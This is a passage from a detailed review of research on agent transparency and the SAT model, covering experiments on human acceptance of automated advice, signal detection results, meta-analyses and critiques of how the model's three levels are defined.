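None of these three experiments tested the revision's main claim, that a person and an agent make better decisions when the person can correct the agent's goals, reasoning and forecasts. Lakhmani's participants could only answer a question with two options, and in the experiment by Wright and colleagues, corrections changed nothing. Gymmy responded to its users, but they could adjust only the number of repetitions, and the stakes were low.

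No one compared a display that shows how the levels influence one another with a display that lists them separately. Lakhmani asked people whether their projected outcome would change if their priority were different, which is a good question about the link between reasoning and projections. But none of the displays was designed to teach people about that link.

The division of labour didn't change during the military tasks either, as the robot always searched the building and the person always watched the area outside. The experiments therefore couldn't show whether information about roles helps when the agent takes over part of someone's job. None of the three experiments varied the agent's reliability between conditions to test whether two-way communication helps people calibrate their trust.

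The IMPACT task would be a good starting point for a direct test. One group could choose between plans A and B, as before. Another could also give the agent new information, such as that the fog had cleared, and get a revised plan. Researchers could then compare the quality of the final plans and the time people took. Some of the intelligence reports should be wrong, because people who can correct the agent could also mislead it by passing on false information.

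### Agent Teaming Situation Awareness

Later work has extended the idea of two-way transparency beyond the display. Holder, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that people and agents can gain, lose and repair their understanding of each other at many stages in a technology's life. For example, a team that learns about a robot's blind spots in training has less to work out from a screen during a mission.

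Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) propose a broader framework in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*. They credit the dynamic SAT model with making communication two-way but argue that it fails to explain why transparency helps. In their view, transparency helps because it activates mental models that teammates share. They also point out that a successful team needs more than transparency.

The first criticism is a little harsh. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues discuss at length how compatible knowledge helps teammates predict each other, although they didn't make it a separate part of their model. The second is more persuasive, because a soldier can understand exactly what a robot is doing and still waste time if they both search the same room.

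In ATSA, the human and the AI system each go through a cycle of exploring the world, updating their picture of it and acting. A third cycle covers the team:

1. Each member passes on the part of its picture that the others need.
2. These parts form a "teaming understanding", which the team uses to make a plan and divide the work.
3. The members carry out their tasks, and their combined actions ("teaming control") either gather more information or change the world.
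4. The new situation changes each member's picture, and the cycle starts again.

For example, a robot might detect heat behind a wall while a soldier hears voices there. The soldier needs to know that the robot has probably found a person, but doesn't need its temperature readings. They might then agree that the robot will look behind the wall while the soldier covers the door. What the robot finds will change how both of them understand the situation.

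Gao and colleagues take the idea of sharing only some information from the theory of distributed situation awareness, which holds that teammates need compatible rather than identical knowledge. The theory could help explain why the second set of icons had so little effect in Lakhmani's experiment, since people already knew what those icons showed.

ATSA covers planning and the division of work more fully than the SAT model, but it is harder to turn into a display. ATSA's "teaming understanding" could include almost anything, while a designer following SAT Level 3 knows to show a forecast and how uncertain it is.

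## Experiments by other laboratories

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia, who consulted the country's defence scientists, ran the largest set of experiments on the SAT levels outside the US Army. Participants chose between unmanned vehicles with advice from a program called the Recommender. In most of these experiments, fuller displays helped people accept good advice, as they did in the Army's IMPACT experiments. But the fuller displays did little to help people reject bad advice, although improvement in rejecting bad advice had been the most promising result of the first IMPACT experiment.

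### The Recommender's task

In each mission, a map shows a search area and two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. The participant has to pick the better vehicle. Each vehicle has scores for how long it will take to arrive, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it will use. Lower is better for all three, and percentages on the screen show how much each score counts in that mission. The map also has hazard symbols, such as a thunderstorm, which change a score by a stated amount if they lie on a vehicle's path.

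The Recommender does the same calculation and proposes one vehicle as plan A and the other as plan B. It is sometimes wrong, because it either leaves out a hazard or adds the wrong amount for one.

Suppose arrival time counts for 80 percent. Vehicle 1 will take 30 minutes, and vehicle 2 will take 39, which is 25 plus 14 for a storm on its path, so vehicle 1 is better. If the Recommender leaves out the storm, it compares 30 minutes with 25 and proposes the wrong vehicle. If it adds only 10 minutes for the storm, it gets 35, which is also wrong, but it still proposes the right vehicle. The researchers included some harmless errors like this so that people couldn't just reject the plan whenever they noticed a mistake.

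The displays differ in how much of the calculation they show. The simplest (roughly Level 1) shows only how heavily the Recommender weighs each score. A medium display (roughly 1+2) adds bar charts of the Recommender's final figures. The fullest (roughly 1+2+3) also shows which hazards the Recommender included and how much it added or subtracted for each. In the example, someone with the medium display would see a bar of 25 minutes for vehicle 2 and have to work out that it should be higher. On the fullest display, they would also see that the storm symbol is missing above the bar.

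The display itself contains the mistake here, whereas the supporting information in the first IMPACT experiment was always accurate. The screen shows everything participants need to find the right answer, so a careful participant could ignore the Recommender.

### Good advice and bad advice

The first results were discouraging. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, greater transparency in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others made people more inclined to agree with the advice, less likely to reject bad plans and worse at telling good plans from bad. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, found no gain in accuracy. Their participants could pay to check the advice with a calculator, and those with the more transparent display checked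 less often. This is a benefit if the display gave them the information they would have got from the calculator, but a worry if they simply assumed that a detailed display was right.

Later experiments were more favourable. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) compared the medium and fullest displays in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Tatasciore and colleagues compared the simplest and fullest displays and also tested statements of confidence. The two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* also compared the simplest and fullest displays, and let people choose between them.

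| Experiment | People | Displays compared | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Time per correct decision | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (2023) | 193 | 1+2 and 1+2+3 | 88% → 94% | No significant change | 18.0 → 13.5 seconds | 57.6 → 53.0 (out of 100) |
| Confidence (2024) | 131 | 1 and 1+2+3 | 86% → 91% | 72% → 73% | 11.7 → 10.7 seconds | 4.5 → 4.2 (out of 10) |
| Choice, first experiment (2025) | 73 | 1 and 1+2+3 | 88% → 92% | No significant change | No significant change | Not measured for each display |
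| Choice, second experiment (2025) | 88 | 1 and 1+2+3 | Higher | No significant change | Faster | No significant change |

In all four experiments, people accepted more good plans with the fullest display, but they did not reject significantly more bad ones. The 2023 figures for good plans come from a stricter test, because people also had to judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

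The researchers use two measures from signal detection theory to separate how well people discriminate from how readily they agree. H is the share of good plans a person accepts, F is the share of bad plans they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the person is better at telling good plans from bad, and a negative c means they tend to agree. In the 2024 experiment, average sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.81 with the simplest display to 2.15 with the fullest, while bias (c) moved from −0.25 to −0.39. People therefore discriminated better but also agreed more readily. They accepted more of the good plans and still accepted about 27 percent of the bad ones.

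With the simplest display in that experiment, the Recommender's advice may have made people faster but probably not more accurate. During practice, without advice, the same people took about 14 seconds and chose the right vehicle about 83 percent of the time. The Recommender was right in 75 percent of the missions. The acceptance and rejection rates imply that, with its advice, people chose correctly 82.5 percent of the time using the simplest display and 86.5 percent using the fullest. They had also had more practice by then, which should have raised both figures.

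The first IMPACT experiment found a much larger improvement in rejecting bad plans. The Australian participants had less room to improve, since they already rejected 72 percent of them with the simplest display, compared with 55 percent in IMPACT. The Recommender's fullest display also lacks IMPACT's notes about what the agent was unsure of. An error appears only as a missing symbol or a wrong number, and people have to compare the display with the map to notice it.

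### When the Recommender is more or less reliable

The Army's experiments on plans and routes kept the agent's error rate constant. In their 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues gave some people a Recommender that was 65 percent reliable and others one that was 90 percent reliable. Each person completed 120 missions with either the medium or the fullest display.

With the medium display, people accepted good plans less often when the Recommender was less reliable, but with the fullest display, the Recommender's reliability made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency kept unreliable automation from leading people to reject more good advice.

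That may be too strong. The researchers also counted people as failing if they accepted a good plan but misjudged the accuracy of the information, even though they had used the advice correctly. Some of the apparent disuse could therefore be a failure to spot harmless errors, which are easier to see on the fullest display. The pattern held when the researchers analyzed only the 90 missions that were identical for both levels of reliability, so differences between missions don't explain it.

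The results for bad plans are more worrying. People with the fullest display rejected 76 percent of the bad plans from the less reliable Recommender but only 65 percent from the more reliable one. This difference is consistent with complacency and suggests that a detailed display may not prevent it. The evidence is weak, however, because the overall test of whether the effect of reliability differed between displays was not significant (p = .12). Also, at 90 percent reliability, only 12 of the 120 missions contained an error, and some of those errors were harmless, so each person's score depends on a few decisions.

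Trust averaged 3.1 out of 5 for the more reliable Recommender and 2.3 for the less reliable one, whichever display people used. The Army's third squad robot study also found that reliability affected trust much more than explanations did. The Recommender's users had little need for a display to help them calibrate their trust, because the researchers had told them that it was either "highly reliable" or "only reasonably reliable" and they got feedback after every mission.

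Other experiments suggest that transparency may not protect people from difficult conditions. Gegoff and colleagues describe an earlier study with a simulated swarm of vehicles, in which transparency improved accuracy and trust but did not change the effects of reliability. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Accuracy fell and workload rose under the shorter limit. The more transparent display improved accuracy overall but didn't reduce the harm from time pressure. The team got a similar result when people had to do another task at the same time.

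### Statements of confidence

An agent can also state its confidence in its advice, which is close to the likelihood information in Level 3. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each plan. The researchers explained that these phrases meant 90 and 60 percent, which matched how often the Recommender was right.

The statements made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but people did pay attention to them. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, people rejected more of its bad plans (74 percent, against 64 percent when it was highly confident) but accepted fewer of its good ones (87 percent, against 91 percent). They became more suspicious without getting significantly better at telling good plans from bad ones. A phrase like "somewhat confident" gives people a reason to doubt the plan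 but, unlike IMPACT's note about fog and speed, doesn't show which part to doubt.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), working in a different laboratory, report much the same result in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. People steered a simulated vessel away from collisions using a program's advice, which was usually right. The two experiments weren't based on the SAT levels, but in one the researchers added confidence estimates to the advice and found no benefit. In the other, they explained which factors the program considered, and people followed the advice more often and steered more safely than in an earlier study. The program's calculation had also changed since that study, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

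Confidence information has helped in at least one case. McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots dealing with icing were less likely to follow wrong advice when they could see how confident the system was. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the pilots' system was right only 25 percent of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots could do well by always rejecting low-confidence advice. That rule would fail with the Recommender, whose "somewhat confident" plans were still right more often than wrong.

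### Letting people choose their display

People might read a full display more carefully if they had asked for it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested this idea in two experiments with a Recommender that was right 80 percent of the time. In the first, students had six seconds to look over each mission before choosing the simplest or the fullest display. In the second, they started with the simplest and could switch at any time with a click.

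The students chose the fullest display in only 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second, although it took no extra time to load and didn't clutter the screen much. Of the 161 students, 33 never chose it. Students in the first experiment tended to choose it for missions they had rated as harder, but not for missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

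Being able to choose the display did not improve people's decisions. Their sensitivity was no better than when the researchers assigned it, and in the first experiment they reported a higher workload when they had to choose.

The researchers also did not replicate an earlier result. When they assigned the displays, the fullest one did not significantly improve sensitivity over the simplest in either experiment, although an analysis that pooled the team's work still showed an advantage for it. In the first experiment, the two displays alternated unpredictably, which may have stopped people from developing a routine for reading either one.

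Practice may also be part of the explanation. In the second experiment, the display made no difference to accuracy or speed during the first 50 missions. By the last 50, people with the fullest display were faster than people with the simplest one and better at telling good plans from bad (by 0.6 standard deviations). This comparison involves only 58 people, with a different group using each display, so it needs repeating. If the result replicates, short experiments may underestimate how much a detailed display helps someone who will use it for months.

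### Ships and experienced users

Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, tested the levels on a different kind of decision, identifying vessels as friendly, neutral or suspect. The participants were 27 staff at Australia's defence science agency. An agent recommended an answer based on data from an unmanned aircraft. The Level 1 display showed possible threats with coloured indicators, the Level 1+2 display added written reasons, and the Level 1+2+3 display added written projections.

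In each session, the agent was wrong about 6 of the 20 vessels that counted towards the results, because it lacked information from the ship's own radar and identification system. The participants could see that information, so they had the kind of outside knowledge that helped students in the first IMPACT experiment. Because there were three possible answers, participants could reject the agent's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one, which was impossible in the IMPACT and Recommender tasks.

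With more transparency, people got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but they also became more inclined to accept recommendations. The same combination appeared in the Recommender experiments, even though that program's mistakes had a different cause. The cause of the agent's mistakes therefore probably doesn't explain why the Australian results differed from IMPACT's.

Trust increased without an increase in workload. People took longer to reject wrong recommendations, but not to accept correct ones. This makes sense because they had to read the agent's reasons and compare them with the radar before rejecting a recommendation.

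Most studies that measured workload found that it stayed the same or fell. Gegoff and colleagues name one exception, an experiment by Guznov and others (2020) in which a robot stated its actions with or without its purpose. They think their own fullest display reduced workload because it used symbols and graphs, while other studies had mostly used text. The slower decisions in the second IMPACT experiment, which relied heavily on text, fit this explanation fairly well.

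For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. By contrast, Chan's participants worked in defence but were not necessarily sailors, and nearly all participants in the Recommender experiments were students. Tatasciore and colleagues list the navigator study among several studies of experts in which performance was generally better with transparency. They also cite it when warning designers to be careful with transparency where decisions are urgent.

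### Separating the levels

A designer with limited space needs to know what each level contributes by itself. In their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues found that every experiment added information cumulatively, as the Recommender experiments also do. Experiments that go straight from Level 1 to 1+2+3 can't separate the gain from Level 2 from the gain from Level 3.

The displays normally come with a recommendation, so Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the effects of the two. They gave 142 students either no extra information, the medium display or the fullest one. Each student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without.

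When people received a recommendation, those who also had extra information chose the right vehicle 91 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent (calculated from the reported averages) for those who had none. The extra information made no significant difference when there was no recommendation, and Gegoff and colleagues conclude that it helped only alongside one. But the direct test of whether its effect depended on the recommendation was not significant (p = .28), so it may have helped somewhat in both cases.

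People were slightly better at judging the accuracy of the information without a recommendation (94 percent) than with one (93 percent). This fits the idea that a recommendation makes people scrutinise a display less, but the difference is too small to matter much in practice.

The medium and fullest displays did not differ significantly in accuracy, but correct decisions took longer with the medium display. They took an average of 19.9 seconds with the medium display, 15.7 with the fullest and 14.2 with no extra information. People with no extra information may have been faster partly because only the others had to judge the accuracy of that information. But that can't explain why the medium display was slower than the fullest. People with the medium display saw the final scores without the steps behind them, so they had to redo the arithmetic to check them.

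The closest thing to a separate test of Level 2 comes from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) adapted the vehicle task from Bhaskara's 2021 experiment and added an agent that keeps a ship on course. Twenty-two students worked with two agents, using a display with Level 1 information and one with Levels 1 and 2. With the fuller display, average accuracy rose from about 75 to 82 percent, and workload fell from 42 to 36 out of 100. Participants' ratings of their own situation awareness on the SART questionnaire rose from 17.5 to 22.6.

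These are large gains for one level, and they contrast with the poor results of the experiment that supplied the task. But Xu and colleagues don't report varying the order of the displays, so practice could have contributed. The fuller display for the ship also included further analysis to help people diagnose a problem, so the agent did more of the work as well as explaining it. Transparency also may not make up for giving someone more to supervise. In an earlier experiment with 12 students, monitoring two agents at once instead of one raised workload by 8.5 points, more than the fuller display reduced it.

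For the vehicle task, Xu and colleagues added the agent's calculation at Level 2, while the Australian researchers show it in full only at Level 3. The two laboratories may therefore agree more than their labels suggest, since people in both worked better or faster when they could see how the agent had reached its scores.

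## What reviews of the experiments conclude

Reviewers mostly agree that people tend to use an agent's advice better when its display shows more of its reasoning. They disagree about whether the experiments support the SAT model itself. Some reviewers have called a study promising while others have called the same study unconvincing, largely because they asked different questions about it.

### What a review can add

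A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. If ten laboratories each ran an experiment as small as the first squad robot one, seven or eight would probably report no significant difference, even if the true effect were medium-sized. Someone who counted those results would wrongly conclude that the display doesn't help.

Reviewers avoid this mistake in a meta-analysis by averaging the effect sizes. One experiment of that size has a margin of error of about 0.7 standard deviations either way, but the average of ten has one of only about 0.2. The average is hard to interpret, though, if the experiments tested very different things. In a narrative review, reviewers describe the studies in words, so they can discuss why the results differ, but the conclusions depend more on their judgement. In a systematic review, they set rules in advance for finding and selecting studies, which makes it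 harder to favour the ones they like.

None of these methods can fix a weakness that all the experiments share, such as an unrealistically high error rate. Reviewers can also miss unpublished experiments, which are more likely to have had disappointing results.

### The early reviews

In a 2017 report for Australia's defence science agency, Bhaskara compared five studies from the Army's programmes, one outcome at a time. Showing operators the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but the display with the most information did not always produce the best results. Bhaskara considered the SAT model a good starting point but thought it was still unclear how much information operators need and what type.

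Usability ratings rose when the agent gave its reasons in the first IMPACT experiment but fell when it did so in the first convoy experiment.

Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, and none measured how accurately people understood the way the agent worked. The model's explanation of why transparency helps depends on both. A study can show that people made better decisions with a fuller display without showing that a better understanding of the agent was the reason.

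The first IMPACT experiment measured misuse, or how often people accepted bad advice, although Bhaskara's report states that only the convoy study did. The experiment offered just two plans, so people who rejected 81 percent of the bad recommendations must have accepted the other 19 percent.

Two more reviews followed in 2020, and van de Merwe and colleagues summarise both. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft covered five experiments and found emerging evidence that transparency makes people's use of automation more accurate. The evidence on situation awareness was more tentative. They also found a possible increase in workload, based on pupil diameter in one study (pupils tend to widen with mental effort). More transparency did not consistently improve performance.

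Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020), in *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, compared the SAT model, its 2018 revision, Lyons's model of what robots and people should know about each other, and the Coactive System Model, in which people should be able to observe, predict and direct the agent. They also reviewed five experiments and concluded that attempts to validate the models were largely incomplete or inconclusive. Even experiments that used the same model for similar tasks had produced inconsistent results.

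Two of their five experiments were also in the review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft, so the two reviews together cover only eight experiments, which is very little evidence for choosing between four models.

### Judging proposals, supervising and watching

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely, for experiments published between 2000 and January 2021 that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work, whichever model the researchers had used. From 1,575 articles they kept 17, the oldest from 2014.

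Eight of the 17 studies were based on the SAT model, one used Lyons's model, and the other eight drew on various ideas. Sample sizes across the 17 ranged from 10 to 176 people. Twelve studies used non-experts, usually students or local residents, and one didn't specify its participants. The remaining four used what the reviewers call subject matter experts, but in two of them these were car drivers. The other two tested the only specialist professionals, who were airline pilots and nuclear control room operators.

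The reviewers grouped the results by what participants had to do.

| Participants' task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an agent's proposals | 6 | Measured in one study, with mixed results | No change found | More accurate decisions in three studies; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise an agent and step in when needed | 5 | Better or unchanged | Lower in three studies, higher in one | Better in three studies, but worse in one nuclear experiment |
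| Only watch an agent | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Measured in one study, with no difference |

The reviewers conclude that transparency helps people judge proposals without adding to their workload, and the evidence on accuracy is clearest for this task. The effect on speed is less certain, because people responded faster in two studies, more slowly in one and at the same speed in another. In the study with airline pilots, participants checked the agent's proposed diversions less when the display was more transparent. They may have saved time because the display already showed what they needed to know, or they may have become complacent.

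In the only study of proposals that measured situation awareness, participants evaluated plans for a helicopter working with unmanned aircraft. Transparency improved their scores on one test, SAGAT, but not their self-ratings on another, SART, which van de Merwe and colleagues suggest may measure confidence more than awareness.

One of the most informative studies on supervision is a set of three nuclear control room experiments by Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson. In the first two, the more transparent displays showed what individual automatic components were doing, and licensed operators responded faster to faults and reported less workload. In the third, an agent started up the whole plant, and additional, separate displays showed its activities. Operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant's processes with those displays than without them.

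Van de Merwe and colleagues think that the operators had trouble watching the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew too much of their attention. If so, designers should add an agent's reasons to the screen that operators already use. In the second IMPACT experiment, people decided more slowly when most of the extra information was in a separate area below the map, which is consistent with this explanation. But the nuclear displays were not based on the SAT levels, so their results are evidence about transparency in general.

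The evidence is too limited to tell whether transparency is less useful to people who only watch. Five of the six studies did not measure performance because participants only monitored the agent.

The comparison between tasks is also only suggestive because the studies differed in their participants, agents and displays too. With five or six studies in each group, any of these differences could produce the pattern. The reviewers did not include trust as an outcome, though they did count correct acceptances and rejections.

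### Two attempts to pool the results

The most favourable review is *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023). Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, report that it found a large benefit to accuracy and a medium benefit to speed. Transparency also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation.

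A large effect is conventionally about 0.8 standard deviations, which means the average person using the more transparent system would do better than about 79 percent of people using the less transparent one. The increase in dependence is harder to judge, because dependence would rise if people accepted more good advice, which is welcome, but also if they accepted more bad advice.

The analysis covered 81 studies and many kinds of transparency. In some studies, people saw the raw data behind the advice or the system's confidence in it, and in others they received instructions about how the system's algorithm worked. A large average effect across such varied studies is a good reason to take transparency seriously, but it provides little evidence about whether the three SAT levels are the right way to divide the information.

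Rajabiyazdi (2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, a talk about a doctoral thesis. Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, and sorted their comparisons by how many types of information the display added. This separates displays that add only the agent's status from those that add its status, reasons and predictions.

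Only ten studies were comparable enough to include in Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, and they did not show that transparency improves task performance on average. The studies do not rule out an effect, because their small number and varied results leave a wide margin of error.

Rajabiyazdi also considered what would happen if a designer made a new system transparent. This is harder to predict than the average effect because the true effect can vary between systems. If the average benefit were 0.4 standard deviations, and the true effects varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.5, transparency would make performance worse in about one system in five, so a designer would still have to test the particular display.

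Rajabiyazdi's thesis concludes that there is "little evidence" that transparency is a generalizable principle. Many papers did not report their data in a usable form, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias. Correcting for publication bias would probably weaken the case for transparency, since researchers are more likely to publish positive results.

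Both conclusions could be right, since transparency could have a large average benefit across 81 varied studies even if ten closely matched ones are inconclusive. The larger analysis has more data, but it is clearer what the researchers were comparing in the smaller one. Rajabiyazdi's comparison is therefore more relevant to someone deciding whether to add one more type of information to a display.

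Neither analysis establishes that better situation awareness causes better performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. This fits the model's assumption that awareness is worth improving, but some of the association may arise because skilled people tend to do well on both. The meta-analysis covered situation awareness in general. The reviews of transparency don't include the Recommender experiments of 2024 and 2025, which came too late for them.

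### The Idaho report on validation

The most detailed criticism of the evidence for the SAT model comes from the nuclear industry, where designers want to know how much of an automated system's workings operators should see. In their Idaho National Laboratory report *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) call the model the most ambitious of its kind. They examine whether researchers have shown that displays express the model faithfully (verification) and that its predictions about people are correct (validation).

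| Outcome | Findings according to the Idaho report |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes improved as predicted, but did not always follow the predicted trend across levels |
| Workload | Mostly weak and non-significant effects; a large effect in one study, on only part of the workload scale |
| Trust | Compelling in some results, but limited to particular blocks of data in others |
| Situation awareness | Not reported in three studies; small gains on some measures in one study; no effect in another |

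The reviews conclude that it would be "premature" to accept the SAT model as verified or validated. On verification, they object that the levels are interpreted inconsistently across displays. On validation, they find the best evidence in task performance and trust but call that evidence "fickle". They also say experiments should include a control group.

The report wrongly credits the SAT model to the US Air Force Research Laboratory instead of the Army Research Laboratory. It also gives the effect sizes for situation awareness in the second squad robot experiment as η² = 0.6 to 0.7, about ten times the values that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report (.061 and .066). This is almost certainly a misplaced decimal point, because Skraaning and colleagues describe the effects as small.

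Some of their evidence on task performance is also weaker than it looks. They cite work by Wright and others from 2016, apparently the convoy experiments, as an example of results that didn't follow the trend across levels. But those experiments varied only the detail within Level 2, so they can't show that adding a whole level doesn't help.

Even so, the verdict was reasonable in 2020. Only one study in the table had found the predicted gains in situation awareness, and only on some measures. A later experiment by Gegoff and colleagues included the kind of control group that Skraaning and colleagues had asked for. Its results support showing people more than a bare recommendation, but they don't validate each level, because people were not significantly more accurate with the fullest display than with the medium one.

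### Why reviewers disagree about the same studies

Bhaskara's 2017 report and the Idaho report by Skraaning and colleagues cover nearly the same Army experiments. Bhaskara found a useful general trend in them, while Skraaning and colleagues found no sufficient basis for accepting the SAT model.

Van de Merwe and colleagues mostly count how many outcomes improved, worsened or stayed the same as displays became more transparent. Improvements outnumber declines, so the evidence looks promising. Skraaning and colleagues ask whether performance, trust and awareness changed as the SAT model predicts with each added level. If showing an agent's reasons helps but adding its predictions does not, the experiment is a success by the first method and at best a partial success by the second.

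Reviews can also reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment if they consider different outcomes. Van de Merwe and colleagues list a Recommender experiment among those where transparency improved decision accuracy. This is apparently the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, in which, according to Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency made people worse at telling good plans from bad.

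Both descriptions could be correct. Suppose that 75 of 100 plans are good. With a simple display, people accept 80 percent of the good plans and reject 80 percent of the bad ones, so they make 80 correct decisions. With a fuller display, they accept 93 percent of the good plans but reject only 55 percent of the bad ones. They make about 84 correct decisions, but they accept more than twice as many bad plans, and their sensitivity (d′) falls from 1.68 to 1.60. A reviewer who counts correct decisions would record an improvement, but one worried about misuse would record a failure, and misuse matters more for a model meant to produce calibrated trust.

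The number of conclusions on each side is weaker evidence than it might seem. The sceptical ones are not independent, because Jamieson co-wrote both the 2020 review with Rajabiyazdi and the Idaho report, and was one of the mentors for Rajabiyazdi's thesis. Bhaskara, Loft and Wickens, who wrote more favourable reviews, have themselves run transparency experiments.

Another reason the reviewers disagree is that the SAT model doesn't make a precise prediction about each level. Skraaning and colleagues expect outcomes to improve as levels accumulate. But the 2014 model allows for situations that don't need every level, so it isn't contradicted when a level adds nothing in one experiment. It is hard to see what result would contradict the model unless its supporters specify in advance which levels should help with which tasks.

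## Ambiguities in the three levels

A precise prediction about each level would also require agreement on what belongs to it. In an experiment by Guznov and others, a robot told its supervisor that it saw an obstacle on the left and would turn right "in order to avoid a collision". The quoted phrase states a goal, which belongs to Level 1, but it also gives the reason for the turn, which belongs to Level 2. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe it as a projected outcome, which would belong to Level 3.

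The main criticism of this kind is in *New Angles on Automation Transparency* (HWR-1250, 2019), which Skraaning, Jamieson and two co-authors wrote for the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. Skraaning and colleagues summarise it in their Idaho report, where they object to the SAT model's weak conceptual foundations, ambiguous content and structure, "conceptual overreach" and unconvincing early evidence. They add that some displays present information at a different level from the intended one, or at several levels at once, and that displays from the Army's own laboratory don't match one another.

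Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson also found that researchers disagreed about which information belongs to each level, and thought this might explain some of the conflicting results. Jamieson worked on all three of these publications, so independent evidence matters more. According to the Idaho report, Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft noticed the inconsistent displays independently.

The Army's own texts support most of these criticisms. Some of the ambiguities make little practical difference, but others change what researchers can conclude from an experiment.

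### Three theories that don't line up

The SAT model draws on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, the belief-desire-intention framework and Lee's 3Ps. Each has three parts, but the model does not place one part of each theory at every SAT level.

Chen and colleagues put purpose, process and performance at Level 1. But Lee's "process" includes how the automation works, which sounds more like Level 2, and "performance" includes reliability, which Chen and colleagues also list at Level 3. Beliefs, desires and intentions fit the levels a little better, with desires and intentions at Level 1 and beliefs at Level 2. However, the Level 1 display in the second squad robot experiment showed what the robot had detected around it and inferred about the squad, which are beliefs. For IMPACT, Chen and colleagues also put sensor feeds, weather reports and known threats at Level 1.

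The theories differ because Endsley describes what a person knows, Rao and Georgeff describe how a program stores its decisions, and Lee describes what people need to know to trust a machine appropriately. Together they make a good list of things to show, but the critics are right that the foundations are weak in the sense that the theories don't provide a rule for sorting the list into levels. For example, if a robot's software registers soft ground ahead, that is both something for the soldier to perceive and the reason the robot turns.

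Skraaning and colleagues don't explain in their summary what they mean by overreach. They may be thinking of trust, because they criticise the assumption that transparency arose in response to the problem of trust in robots. People trust or distrust machines for many reasons unrelated to the information on a screen, and a good display can have benefits other than better-calibrated trust. The 2014 report leaves out both points when it links information to trust and trust to correct use. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues partly corrected this in 2018 by making good joint decisions a separate aim of the model.

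HWR-1250 also objects to the word "transparency", because engineers use it in two opposite senses. In remote control, a transparent system is one the operator doesn't notice, so that working on a distant object feels like working on it directly. Skraaning and colleagues call this "seeing-through". The SAT model uses the word to mean "seeing-into", where the operator can observe what the automation is doing. They would prefer to call this "apparency", a term Sheridan and Verplank used in 1978.

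They use the Boeing 737 MAX to show why the choice between the two matters. The aircraft had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing expected it to work unnoticed and left it out of the flight crew's manual. Faulty sensors set it off on two flights, and both planes crashed after the pilots fought a system they had no way to understand. But electronic stability control in cars also works unnoticed, and it saves thousands of lives a year.

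The SAT levels don't help a designer decide whether a system should be transparent to its operator at all. This gap is small for the model's intended use, because a person who has to approve a robot's proposal needs to see it.

### Information that appears at several levels

Chen and colleagues list "history of past performance" among the reasons at Level 2 and among the agent's limitations at Level 3. Both placements are defensible. If a vehicle got stuck on two of its last five muddy routes, that is a reason to send a different vehicle and a basis for predicting trouble. A designer would probably show the record once, and the operator wouldn't care which level it came from.

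The SAT model puts the agent's "planning process" at Level 1 and its "reasoning process" at Level 2, although the two sound like the same thing. Chen and colleagues explain that Level 1 includes only rudimentary details of the planning process, such as the routes the agent might take. Level 1 then contains the options and Level 2 contains the reasons for choosing between them, which is a workable distinction.

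Missing information is harder to assign to a level. In the 2014 sketch of the squad robot's display, an icon for missing data on signal strength belongs to Level 2. For IMPACT, an out-of-date weather report is a limitation at Level 3. In the second IMPACT experiment, the researchers showed what the agent didn't know as part of its uncertainty, in a separate step after all three levels. A designer showing the operator that the agent has no recent weather report could follow any of these examples.

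Hazards first appeared at different levels in two experiments on the same robot. The 2014 sketch has hazard icons at Level 2, and in the experiment by Boyce and colleagues, the zones of shelling and difficult terrain first appeared on the second of the three displays. In the next experiment, the Level 1 display already showed hazards that the robot had detected, and Level 2 added an icon for the robot's top motivator.

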